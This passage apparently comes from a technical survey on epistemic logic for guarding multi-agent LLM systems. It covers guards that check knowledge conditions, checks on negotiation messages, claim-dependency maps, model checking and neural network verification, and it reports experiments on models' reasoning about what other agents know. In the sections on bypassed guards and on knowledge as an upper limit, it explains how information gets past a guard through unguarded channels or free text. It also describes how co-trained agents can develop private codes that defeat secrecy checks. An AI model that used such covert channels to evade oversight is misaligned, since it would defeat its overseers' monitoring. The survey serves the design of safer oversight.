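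*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* describes a design of this kind, EPLA (short for Epistemic Probabilistic Language Agents), built around a symbolic record of what each agent knows. A decision goes through these steps:

1. The language model receives the task, relevant entries from memory and a summary of the record.
2. It proposes an action in a fixed format that names the type of action, the agents involved and the evidence.
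3. The guard tests the action's condition against the record itself, not the summary.
4. If the condition holds, the system logs the action and updates the record. Only then does it carry out any outside effect, such as a database write.
5. If the condition fails, the guard refuses and reports which condition failed, so the model can make a better proposal.

A separate component tracks uncertain beliefs. The language model can use these beliefs when choosing what to propose, but they don't count towards meeting a knowledge condition. A human reviewer can authorise a new action or change a rule, but can't declare a failed condition true.

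During steps 3 and 4, someone could withdraw the approval after the guard has tested B's condition but before the system logs the action, which would make the test out of date. EPLA therefore requires the system to test the condition and log the action on the same version of the record, or to test again if the record has changed. This requirement is an instruction to whoever builds the system, and the paper's formal model doesn't cover it.

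### The gossip protocols behind EPLA

EPLA's theorems are about gossip protocols, a standard setting for studying how information spreads through private conversations. Each agent starts with one secret. Agents call each other in pairs and share every secret they have. The usual goal is for every agent to learn every secret. Four agents a, b, c and d can do this in four calls: a–b, c–d, a–c and b–d.

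In an epistemic gossip protocol, an agent's knowledge determines which calls it may make. In one such protocol, Learn New Secrets, agent *a* may call agent *b* only if *a* doesn't yet know *b*'s secret. Agents don't notice calls between others, but they remember their own calls and which secrets they had after each one. The secrets matter as well as the calls because if *a* calls *c* after *c* has talked to *b*, *a* learns two secrets instead of one.

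The paper's example has three agents, uses this rule, and covers the first two proposals in the table. The last two proposals continue the example.

| Proposed call | Guard | a has | b has | c has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | Permits, since a lacks b's secret | a, b | a, b | c |
| a–b again | Refuses, since a now has b's secret | a, b | a, b | c |
| a–c | Permits, since a lacks c's secret | a, b, c | a, b | a, b, c |
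| b–c | Permits, since b lacks c's secret | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

At the end everyone has all three secrets, but b doesn't know that a has c's secret. If a had never called c, b would still have made the same two calls and had the same secrets after each. To determine b's nested knowledge, a guard therefore has to consider every history of calls that would have looked the same to b, not just the last row of the table.

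The paper proves several results about such guards. The simplest is that if the guard permits a call, the call's condition is true in the record. This follows directly from how the guard works.

In EPLA, each agent assigns a weight to every history it can't rule out, and knowledge is defined as probability one. The main theorem is that the weights don't affect knowledge conditions as long as they are all positive and have a finite sum. If p is false in even one history that B can't rule out, that history has some weight, so B's probability for p is below one. So the guard will refuse even if B is 99.9% sure of the approval. New evidence that changes the probabilities of histories doesn't change the guard's decisions unless it rules a history out.

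Another theorem guarantees that an algorithm can always evaluate the guard's condition when agents may call each other in any order and conditions do not place one knowledge operator inside another. The theorem covers "A knows that B has A's secret", which includes A's rule for closing the request if A's secret is whether the change has approval. It does not cover "A knows that B knows that A has B's secret", and it gives no limit on how long the evaluation takes.

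A guard can prevent bad actions but can't make the language model propose good ones. The last theorem therefore assumes that at every step the model has at least a fixed chance ε of proposing a call that brings the goal closer, and that no other call moves it further away. If the goal is at most n such calls away, reaching it takes at most n/ε proposals on average. In the three-agent example, the agents initially lack a total of six secrets, and every permitted call supplies at least one. If the model proposes a useful call at least one time in ten, the agents should need at most 60 proposals on average.

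The paper reports no implementation results, so nobody has yet shown how often a language model's proposals would pass the guard or how long the checks would take. EPLA has action types for messages and announcements, but the paper defines only how calls change the record. Gossip calls also never get lost, whereas A's messages can. To use EPLA for A and B, a designer would have to specify who observes each message and what they learn from it, for example with event models.

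### When a message bypasses the guard

A guard's conclusion can follow from its record and still be false. Suppose the guard lets B make the change only if the record shows that B knows p. All messages between A and B pass through the guard, but the reviewer who approves changes can also email A directly, bypassing the guard.

| Event | In the guard's record | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| A reads that the change has approval | A knows p | A knows p |
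| A tells B through the guard | A and B know p | A and B know p |
| The reviewer emails A to withdraw the approval | A and B know p | p is false, and only A has found out |
| B proposes the change, and the guard permits it | B knows p | B makes an unapproved change |

The guard worked correctly, because "B knows p" was true in its record. But p was actually false, so B couldn't have known it. The model behind the record had no run in which the approval is withdrawn without the guard being notified. The solution is to make withdrawals take effect only through the record, or to have the database check the approval again when B writes.

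If the guard misses a message, it can also fail to account for what an agent knows, just as a specification can if it omits an observation. If A tells B about the approval over an unguarded channel, the guard merely blocks a change that B could safely make. But suppose M may review A's decision only while M doesn't know what it was. If A writes the decision to an unguarded file and M reads it, the guard will still let M review the decision.

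Information can also get past the guard inside a permitted message. EPLA's actions can include free text alongside structured fields. If the fields describe a test report and the text adds "and the change has approval", the readers learn p, but a record updated only from the fields won't show it.

A designer can start by listing every connection through which information reaches each agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives what agents can know from a wiring diagram of these connections. For example, if no wires connect the agents, they can all know something only if it was in the input they shared at the start. But a diagram that omitted the reviewer's email would lead to the same mistake as before.

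Testing the record against new observations also helps. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents in wireless networks. Each agent keeps its own possible-worlds model and uses it to predict its next observation. If the predictions are far off several times within a short period, the agent revises its model. A guard could similarly compare its record with the approval database from time to time. This would reveal the withdrawal, though possibly after B had acted.

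### Checking messages during a negotiation

A simpler approach is to check each message against fixed rules, without recording what the agents know. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a checking program between agents that negotiate over A2A. The rules specify which fields a message must have and which conditions it must meet, such as that turn numbers must go up by one and nobody may move the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the program delivers it with a note.

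In a sealed-bid auction, no bidder should know another's bid before the auction closes, so one rule makes the program deliver bids only to the auctioneer until then. This keeps the bids secret only if the bidders have no other source, such as a shared log.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the checks by having two agents negotiate how to divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, while the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, an efficiency of 75%. They ran 30 trials in each condition with two models, both well behind the strongest models of 2026.

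| Model | Condition | Trials with a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
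| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

The message format accounts for most of the improvement. The higher rate of deals is partly a scoring error, because two of the three free conversations with Llama 3.1 that were counted as failures had ended in agreements that the scoring program missed. Adding the checks hardly changed average efficiency but made results more consistent. The gain in consistency is clear for Llama 3.1, but for Llama 4 Scout it is small enough to be due to chance.

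The auction experiment shows that checks on messages can't detect untruthful bids. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. The agent who valued the item at 90 won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, but Llama 3.1's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 85 is a valid message, and the checking program can't identify it as untruthful because the message doesn't contain the bidder's true value.

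In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they reached a deal in only 1 of 24 trials. The code gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the task couldn't have tested the checks anyway.

### Checking that a claim still has support

Language models sometimes keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected in the conversation. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a runtime check for this problem in *Grounded Continuation*. A language model, the interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining it or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a map that shows how the claims depend on each other and which ones still stand.

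Suppose the map for A and B contains four claims:

- c1: the change has approval.
- c2: the tests have passed.
- c3: B may make the change, because of c1 and c2.
- c4: the release can go out tonight, because of c3.

A now reports that the approval has been withdrawn, so c1 no longer stands. If B's model writes "I'm making the change now", the program follows the links from c3, reaches c1, and flags the sentence as unsupported. The program can also follow the links backwards from c1 to find everything the withdrawal affects, which is c3 and c4 but not c2. Both searches take time proportional to the size of the map and don't need a language model.

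He and colleagues prove that the program accepts a sentence exactly when every claim it reaches in the map still stands. The proof assumes that someone has matched the sentence to the right claim and that an attacker can't change the map or the conversation record. The proof doesn't show that the map is complete. If the interpreter had missed the link from c3 to c1, the program would have accepted B's sentence.

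The check also doesn't establish what B knows, because it uses only the links and whether each claim stands, not the possible-worlds model included in the full design. It can show that the conversation no longer supports the approval, but not whether B has read A's latest message.

The experiments mostly measured how well language models answer questions using the map, which is related to, but not the same as, catching unsupported sentences. They compared the map with retrieval, which searches the conversation for relevant passages and gives them to the model.

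| Test | With retrieval | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Current value of a fact, range over five models | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| Questions that link several facts, range over five models | 4–13% | 64–74% |
| First two revisions all handled correctly, GPT-4o | 51% | 63% |
| All seven revisions handled correctly, GPT-4o | 24% | 35% |
| Long conversations, evidence later revised (score from 0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
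| Long conversations, evidence not revised (score from 0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The map helps when information has changed and makes little difference otherwise. In the first four rows, the program received the updates in structured form from the benchmark. In the last two, the interpreter extracted them from ordinary text.

Finding what a withdrawal affects requires following the links all the way. Following every link found exactly the right claims in all 64 test scenarios, while looking only one link away did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain of claims, and 61 when given the full case file, so the program's advantage here is mainly speed and cost. A search takes less than a microsecond even after 2,000 turns, though building the map requires many calls to the interpreter.

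### Translating a situation into a formal model

A language model can translate a described situation into input for a model checker instead of tracking a whole conversation. The checker then does the logical reasoning needed to answer questions about who knows what. Its answers are correct for the model it receives, but whether that model matches the actual situation depends on the translation.

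Two small mistakes in the SMCDEL file for the lost message show the risk. The file contains a law that a message arrives only if the change has approval. If the language model leaves this law out, the checker includes a fourth state, in which a message arrives without approval, and wrongly reports that B doesn't know about the approval even after receiving the message. If the language model instead lists the approval among the things B observes, the checker wrongly reports that A always knows that B knows, which would mean A could safely close the request even when the message was lost. Both files are valid input, so the checker reports no error. A person can catch such mistakes by running queries about facts that are plain from the description, such as whether B can learn of the approval without a message.

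He and colleagues measured how accurately language models translate conversation into their eight operations. They wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a failing system. Four of the turns change which claims stand or introduce a new possibility. The interpreting model received the definitions of the operations and, at some points, the current state of the map. The table shows how often it chose exactly the right set of operations for a turn.

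| Interpreter | All 13 turns | The four key turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 0% |

If every turn had an independent 63% chance of being right, the chance of translating all 13 correctly would be about 1 in 400. But many errors wouldn't affect the answer to a particular question, and partly correct sets count as wrong here. Simple text is much easier. On a benchmark where someone edits a list of facts, GPT-4o correctly recorded a removal in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and one short conversation is too little to predict how current models would do.

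The choice of formal operations also limits what a translation can express. In this system, observing a fact corresponds to a public announcement, which doesn't suit a private message from A to B or a message that B may have missed.

### Verifying the network itself

The most direct approach is to prove that the trained network behaves correctly, without a guard or a translation. Researchers have done this for small networks that control aircraft or simulated robots.

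The method relies on the fact that many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and in both cases its output is a linear function of its input. A verifier can therefore write the whole network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit. It does the same for the environment and adds the condition that a failure occurs. As in bounded model checking, a solution describes a failure, and if a solver proves that no solution exists, the system is safe for the number of steps covered.

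*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to two aircraft on a possible collision course. Each aircraft had nine networks that produced advice for the pilot, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. An ordinary rule then determined which accelerations the pilot could choose. The tool checked formulas such as "the first pilot has a strategy that leaves the aircraft safely apart after k steps". The value of k has to be fixed because no algorithm can answer such questions in general without a limit on the number of steps.

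*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to any number of identical agents. It reduces the question to one about a limited number of agents, so the verifier doesn't need to check every group size separately.

The agents in both papers perceive their surroundings through networks without internal memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Its tool first calculates a range of possible values for each unit and passes these ranges forward through time. This is fast, but the calculated ranges can be much wider than the network's true ranges.

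In one of their examples, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network's output at time t is

z_t = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_{t−1}), with z₀ = 0.

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Using these ranges separately, the tool can show only that z grows by at most 1 per step, so z₃ could be as high as 3. But the second term is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at 0. The exact method finds this because it tracks how the two terms depend on the same inputs. It is much slower, so Hosseini and colleagues first use the ranges to determine which units are always on or always off, which leaves fewer cases for the solver.

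Their tool can also prove some statements with no time limit, such as "the pole always stays upright". It looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and the system can never leave. If the pole is upright in all of those states, it stays upright forever. No algorithm can prove or disprove every such statement, so the tool sometimes returns "unknown".

| Task | Network for each agent | Result |
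|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole forever | Two recurrent layers of 16 units | Proved in 5 to 12 seconds |
| Balance a pole forever | One recurrent layer of 32 units | Two of four questions unfinished after 10,000 seconds |
| Keep a lunar lander's angle within limits at step 10 | Two recurrent layers of 32 units | About 7 to 9 minutes |
| Reach landmarks, two or four agents | Two recurrent layers of 8 units | Up to 9 steps, with time growing almost exponentially |

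Language models have billions of parameters, far beyond this range, and a different structure, the transformer. He et al. cite a proof that, for one simplified class of transformers, even deciding whether the network accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete.

None of the three papers on verifying networks includes knowledge operators. Akintunde and colleagues check what agents can bring about, and the other two check how the system develops over time. This reflects a wider pattern, since the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. Hosseini and colleagues note that their formulas could easily refer to a network's memory. Testing whether B knows p would also require searching for a second run in which B's memory and observations are the same but p is false. If the memory consists of real numbers,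 even a tiny difference would mean that B could tell the two runs apart.

As in ordinary model checking, Moses's principle means that B's own rule can be stated without the knowledge operator if B is a deterministic network, but secrecy and nested knowledge still require the operator.

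## What a knowledge formula means for a learned agent

The definition of K applies to anything with a local state, including a neural network, but it doesn't cover how an agent gets from its information to its actions. This omission hardly matters for a processor running a short program, but it does for a language model, which may fail to draw a conclusion, lose part of its context or interpret a message in a way the sender didn't intend.

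### Knowing the factors of a public key

Suppose A signs its approvals with RSA, a scheme in which the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can forge A's signature. A toy key might contain 10,403, which is 101 × 103. Arithmetic is the same in every run, so if B's context includes this key, A's primes are 101 and 103 at every point that B can't distinguish from the actual one. B therefore knows the primes by definition. It would also know them for a real key of 617 digits, although RSA is secure only because finding them takes far too long.

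This is logical omniscience, and it makes some secrecy requirements impossible to meet in the model. If M sees an encrypted message and the public key, and only one text could have produced that message, M knows the text. Modellers usually avoid this by recording only that M saw some encrypted message, as in the earlier example. This builds the assumption that M can't break the encryption into the list of observations, where a reader may not notice it.

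K can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Suppose B's context contains forty access rules that together imply the change has approval. K_B p is then true, but B's model may never combine the rules.

### Logics for agents that miss consequences

In 1988 Fagin and Halpern gave each agent, at each world, a set of formulas that it is *aware* of. An agent explicitly knows a formula if it knows it in the usual sense and is also aware of it:

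X_i φ ↔ K_i φ ∧ Aware_i φ.

If "101 divides A's key" isn't in B's awareness set, B doesn't explicitly know it. The modeller may put any formulas in the set, so this logic can represent any pattern of oversights but can't be used to predict which ones an agent will have. One restriction makes an agent aware of every formula that uses only words in its vocabulary. This suits an agent that has never heard of approvals, but it doesn't help with the key, because B has the words to state the factors and so again counts as explicitly knowing them.

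Algorithmic knowledge puts a procedure into the agent's local state instead. Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed it in 1994, and Halpern and Riccardo Pucella later applied it to security protocols. Given a formula and the agent's data, the procedure answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the agent knows the formula algorithmically if the answer is "yes". For example, a procedure that tries dividing 10,403 by every number from 2 to 100 finds no factor, but it would find one if it also tried 101.

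Halpern and Pucella can thus describe an attacker that decrypts messages with the keys it holds but can't work out new ones. But a secrecy proof then covers only attackers that use that procedure. For a language model, the procedure would be the network with its prompt and sampler, and it would sometimes answer "yes" when the formula is false. Algorithmic knowledge would no longer imply truth, so someone would have to measure how often the answers are right.

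Emiliano Lorini models an agent's beliefs starting from its belief base, which contains the statements the agent holds. In *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing*, de Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023) define the agent's *explicit* beliefs as the formulas in this base. The agent considers possible every state in which all of those formulas are true, and it *implicitly* believes whatever holds in all of these states.

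Their example is a hiring committee with three members and three candidates. Each member secretly votes for one candidate, but may not vote for the candidate with the same number as their own. Everyone then learns that only candidates 2 and 3 received votes. Member 2 must have voted for candidate 3, and member 3 for candidate 2, but member 1 could have chosen either. So member 1 implicitly knows every vote, although its base contains only its own vote.

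A secrecy check on explicit beliefs would have missed this. An agent with "p and q" in its base doesn't explicitly believe p. Implicit belief, like K, is closed under logical consequence. The approach suits an agent whose context someone has translated into formulas, but it doesn't predict which conclusions a language model will reach.

### What belongs to the local state

All these definitions depend on what the modeller includes in the local state. For an ordinary program, *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) includes the current position in the program and the values of its variables. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) uses the messages an agent has sent and received, which an outsider can reconstruct from a log.

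Neither definition quite fits a language-model agent. It can draw on its weights, its context and external stores such as databases, as Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. A message log may include text the agent no longer has and omit files it has read. Under the definition used so far, the weights and context count, and so do a file's contents once the agent has read them.

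To save time, the software that runs a model caches intermediate results for the text processed so far. If the cache matches the text in the context, it adds no information. But the results for later text depend on the earlier text, so if a framework deletes the earlier text and its cached results but keeps the rest of the cache, traces of the deleted text may remain. To make M forget p, the framework must recompute the cache from the shortened text, and that text must not reveal p either.

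Shortening the context can also remove knowledge that B needs. Suppose A's approval message has been cut but B's reply, "Approval noted", remains. If B writes this only after an approval, B still knows p. But a model that samples its output may occasionally write "Approval noted" when there was no approval. Then p is false in some run with the same context, so B doesn't know p. Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't reliably solve this, because many models still vary their output, as La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. It is safer to have an ordinary program write the note.

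Some frameworks delete a model's reasoning after each turn and keep only its answer. If the forty access rules are still in the context, B formally loses no knowledge, because K_B p holds for every p the rules imply. In practice, B has to work out the approval again and may fail this time.

Older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation that permanently added a fact to a database. Language models have no real equivalent, according to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. Putting a new fact in the prompt affects the current session but doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning can change them, but it is expensive and alters the model in other ways too.

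Suppose B learned in training that a change needs one approval, but the company may since have raised the number to two. If the model of the system includes both possibilities, B doesn't know how many approvals a change needs, however confidently it answers, because its weights are the same in both. If the model's author leaves out the possibility that the rule changed, B counts as knowing that a change needs one approval.

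Retraining changes the weights and can change how B acts on the same context, so tests of the old version may no longer apply. It can also give an agent facts that no message gave it, for example if the developer trains M on old approval logs. A secrecy specification that covers only events after M is switched on would miss this channel.

### The dispute over FIPA-ACL

Even a complete record of the messages B received doesn't determine what they mean. An event model needs a precondition for each message, but "looks good to me" may mean that A approves the change or only that the code is tidy. The EPLA design described earlier therefore gives free-form messages no formal meaning. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* lists what such a meaning would require: a language for the content, rules about who receives and observes a message, a policy on truth and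 ambiguity, and exact preconditions and effects.

Designers of software agents tried to fix the meaning of messages long before language models. KQML, from the early 1990s, gave messages types such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor was the Agent Communication Language (ACL) of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). FIPA (2000) states the condition for agent i to inform agent j of φ in terms of i's beliefs:

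Bel_i φ ∧ ¬Bel_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ).

Here Bel_i means "i believes", Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure but leans one way. So A may inform B of the approval only if A believes it was given and doesn't believe that B already has a view on whether it was. The intended effect is that B comes to believe the approval was given. Under this definition, A cannot remind B of an approval that A believes B already knows about.

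Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, precisely formulated the question of whether an independent observer could determine if a program obeys such a definition. This was difficult because nobody knew how to assign FIPA's beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program. According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), Wooldridge also saw the amount of computation needed for checking as a major obstacle.

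In the 1999 paper, Wooldridge replaced belief with the knowledge operator K. An agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ in the sense of local states, and may ask whether φ only if it knows neither φ nor its negation. One example program sets x to 5, adds 1 until x exceeds 6, and then informs another agent that x is greater than 6. The program obeys the rule for informing because it knows the values of its own variables.

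This gives the condition an exact meaning, but checking it requires the program's code, which an outside observer may not have. Omniscience is again a problem, because B "knows" whether 101 divides A's key and so may not ask anyone.

Munindar Singh rejected private mental states as the basis for a standard. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that communication is public while beliefs are private, and that even full knowledge of how an agent works doesn't determine its beliefs uniquely. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended. On this view, when A informs B of p, A takes on three public commitments:

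- to B, that p is true;
- to B, that A believes p;
- to the group they belong to, that A has good reason to know p.

M can check the first commitment against the approval record without looking inside A. The second is still hard to check, although M may catch A contradicting itself. Singh defines a promise as a commitment that something will eventually happen, so promises, like the other rules M monitors, need a deadline before M can check them.

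Commitments settle who is responsible for a false message, but they don't give B the knowledge its rule requires. B learns p from the message only if A never sends it without approval. If A can break its commitment, there is a run in which B receives the same message and p is false.

Others tried to keep some role for belief. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) defines messages for one agent programming language, so their meaning can refer to how agents in that language work. Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues (2006) agreed that outsiders generally can't determine an agent's beliefs, but thought commitments were not yet well enough understood. They based the meaning of FIPA's messages on what agents have publicly expressed. In the related paper *Grounding and the expression of belief*, Gaudou, Herzig and Longin call information *grounded* when a group has publicly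 expressed and established it. An observer can check whether A has publicly asserted p, whatever A privately believes.

Most systems of language models went back to plain text. La Malfa and colleagues, who include Wooldridge, warn that the field is revisiting problems that earlier agent research had addressed. They favour structured languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL for exchanges that a fixed routine can handle, but also discuss the opposing view that natural language is enough. Chopra and colleagues call FIPA's approach long outdated and prefer commitments. They note that a "quote" can be the last price on an exchange or an offer to sell. Labelling a message "inform" doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

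Yuan and colleagues recommend that each operation state its preconditions, its guaranteed effects and the evidence it requires. For A and B, an ordinary program could copy the approval and its record number into a fixed field, and B's rule could refer only to that field. The meaning of "approved" would then depend on the copying program and the record, which are much easier to check than A's language model.

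### Testing whether agents use a word alike

Some requests don't fit into a fixed field. One agent may ask another to "flag high-risk cases" when the two disagree about what counts as high risk. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how agents use terms. Drawing on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, it defines what a term means to an agent by the cases in which the agent would accept or reject the term.

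Two agents judge whether a term applies to each of the same recorded cases, and a public ledger stores their answers. The agents contradict each other when one accepts the term for a case and the other rejects it. A term passes if an upper confidence bound on the contradiction rate is below a chosen threshold and both agents give definite answers often enough. For important decisions, the agents use only terms that have passed. With a threshold of 5% and 95% confidence, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass if there are no contradictions, and at least 87 if there is one.

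The guarantee is limited because a bad term can still pass by luck. A term whose true contradiction rate is above 5% has at most roughly a 5% chance of passing, so if someone tests 100 such terms, about five could pass.

The researchers simulated pairs of agents with six colour terms:

| How the agents differed | Contradictions with all terms | With certified terms only | Average number of terms certified |
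|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Some terms had drifted | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The reduction in the last row is 96%, but in 95 of its 100 runs no term passed, so the agents had no shared vocabulary left. A content moderation test on two fine-tuned versions of a small language model had a similar drawback. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, which left the agents without "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate".

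Repeating the tests after retraining can catch changes in how an agent uses a term. When the researchers changed one agent's use of a term partway through a simulation, contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting led to the term's removal, which brought the rate back to about 2%. But each test covers a single term, so two agents that agree on "high" and "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk".

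Agreement on a word doesn't give B knowledge either. A and B may both call a change "approved" when its approval has lapsed, and even if contradictions are rare, B will misread A in some runs. The tests can support an estimate of how likely B is to understand a message correctly, which is useful when a rule allows exceptions. They also assume that agents answer honestly, so they depend on the same sincerity that FIPA's critics couldn't verify. Schoenegger and colleagues thought that sustained deception was probably beyond the models of the time, and suggested unannounced tests for more capable ones.

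### Knowledge as an upper limit

Omniscience is less of a problem if we read K as a limit on what an agent could do with its information. Moses's principle relies on a deterministic agent acting the same way at points it can't distinguish. A network that samples its actions makes the change with the same probability a at all such points. If B is such a network, and p is true at one of these points and false at another, B wrongly holds back with probability 1 − a at the first and wrongly acts with probability a at the second. These error probabilities add up to 1, so more training, a larger model or a better prompt can change a but can't reduce the sum.

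So training can't make up for a lost approval message, but B can still guess. If 90% of the changes B sees in this situation have been approved, always making the change is right 90% of the time, though it doesn't satisfy a rule that allows no exceptions.

Secrecy can also fail when an agent guesses well without knowing. Suppose M sees only how long A takes to send an encrypted message. For approved changes the delay is one second in 99% of cases and three seconds otherwise, and for unapproved changes these rates are reversed. M never knows whether a change is approved, because both delays can occur either way. But if half of all changes are approved, M can guess correctly 99% of the time, and a network trained on past traffic could easily learn to do this. A secrecy requirement for learned agents should therefore limit how confident M can become from its observations, as well as what M can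 know.

The limit holds only if the model includes every channel, and other agents' choices are channels that are easy to overlook. Suppose the specification lets A answer B with either "ok" or "done", whether or not the change has approval. All four combinations of answer and approval status are then possible, so B learns nothing about p from either word. Suppose a developer then trains A and B together and rewards them when B makes the right changes. A may learn to write "ok" for approved changes and "done" for the others. If it does, only two combinations occur, and B knows p whenever it reads "ok".

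This is a realistic worry, since agents trained together on shared tasks often develop private codes, as Schoenegger and colleagues note. A proof that covers any trained B may fail when A is trained too. To cover both, the author has to show that B can't learn p under *any* rule A might use to choose its words and timing. An ordinary program can ensure this by sending B the same text at the same time in every case, provided A has no other way to reach B.

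A positive result shows that B could follow a correct rule, but not that its network does. If the approval has arrived in a fixed field, K_B p holds, and a correct rule is to make the change when the field contains the approval. But a network that ignores its input and always waits would have the same context, and so the same knowledge. B may also overlook the field in a long prompt, mistake it for approval of another change, or sample the wrong action.

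A correct rule for extracting information may be of little use if applying it takes a lot of computation. For example, some function maps every public key to its prime factors, but computing it for a real key takes too long. When B has to know p, the specification should therefore require more than K_B p. It could require, for instance, that p can be established by a simple test on a named field, which a guard can run. Without a guard, only experiments with B's network can show how often it uses the information it has received.

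The distinction also helps when B wrongly fails to make an approved change. If K_B p was false, the designer has to get more information to B, and retraining B won't help. If K_B p was true and the field was easy to read, the message gave B the information it needed, but B didn't use it correctly.

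## Testing what language models know about other agents

A knowledge formula sets a limit on what an agent can do with its information, and only experiments can show how close a language model comes to that limit. For agents like A and B, it matters whether a model can work out what another agent knows and whether it acts on the result.

### Puzzles with full and partial views

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested nine models on 1,400 puzzles of the muddy children type. Each puzzle has ten agents, and the model plays one of them. It is told that at least q agents have some property, such as a muddy forehead, and which agents said in earlier rounds that they knew their own status. It then has to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it has the property itself. The researchers asked only in the first round in which the agent can work out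 the answer, so "I don't know" is always wrong.

Three of the seven stories are classics that probably appear many times in models' training data. The other four are new, including one about gymnasts who may have reached an Olympic final. Each story has 100 versions in which every agent sees all the others and 100 in which a random table determines who sees whom.

With full views, an agent can find the answer by counting. If it sees m muddy foreheads, it can tell in round m − q + 2 whether its own is muddy. It answers "no" if the muddy children said in the previous round that they knew, and "yes" otherwise. A model that has learned this rule can answer without reasoning about what anyone knows.

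The rule fails when children have only partial views. Suppose at least two of three children are muddy. You see that child 2 is muddy, but you can't see child 1, who sees both you and child 2. By counting, you would answer "yes" in round 1, which is premature because child 1 may be the second muddy child. You have to wait for child 1's answer. If child 1 knows its own status, it must see only one muddy forehead, so you are clean. If it doesn't know, it sees two, so you are muddy.

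The table gives scores for the four models that did well on the muddy children puzzle with full views. The score, macro F1, averages how well a model identifies the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. A perfect model gets 1, and one that picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability gets about 0.5.

| Model | Classic stories, full view | Classic stories, partial view | New stories, full view | New stories, partial view |
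|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference to scores as long as everyone could see everyone. When some could see only part of the group, every model scored about 0.5, which is chance level, or lower. A score below 0.5 can come from answering "I don't know" too often, which for B would mean waiting unnecessarily rather than making a forbidden change.

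The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, got only 46% to 52% of the muddy children puzzles right even with full views. The prompt asked for the answer on the first line and the explanation below it, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies had to answer before working out the puzzle. This may explain some of these results.

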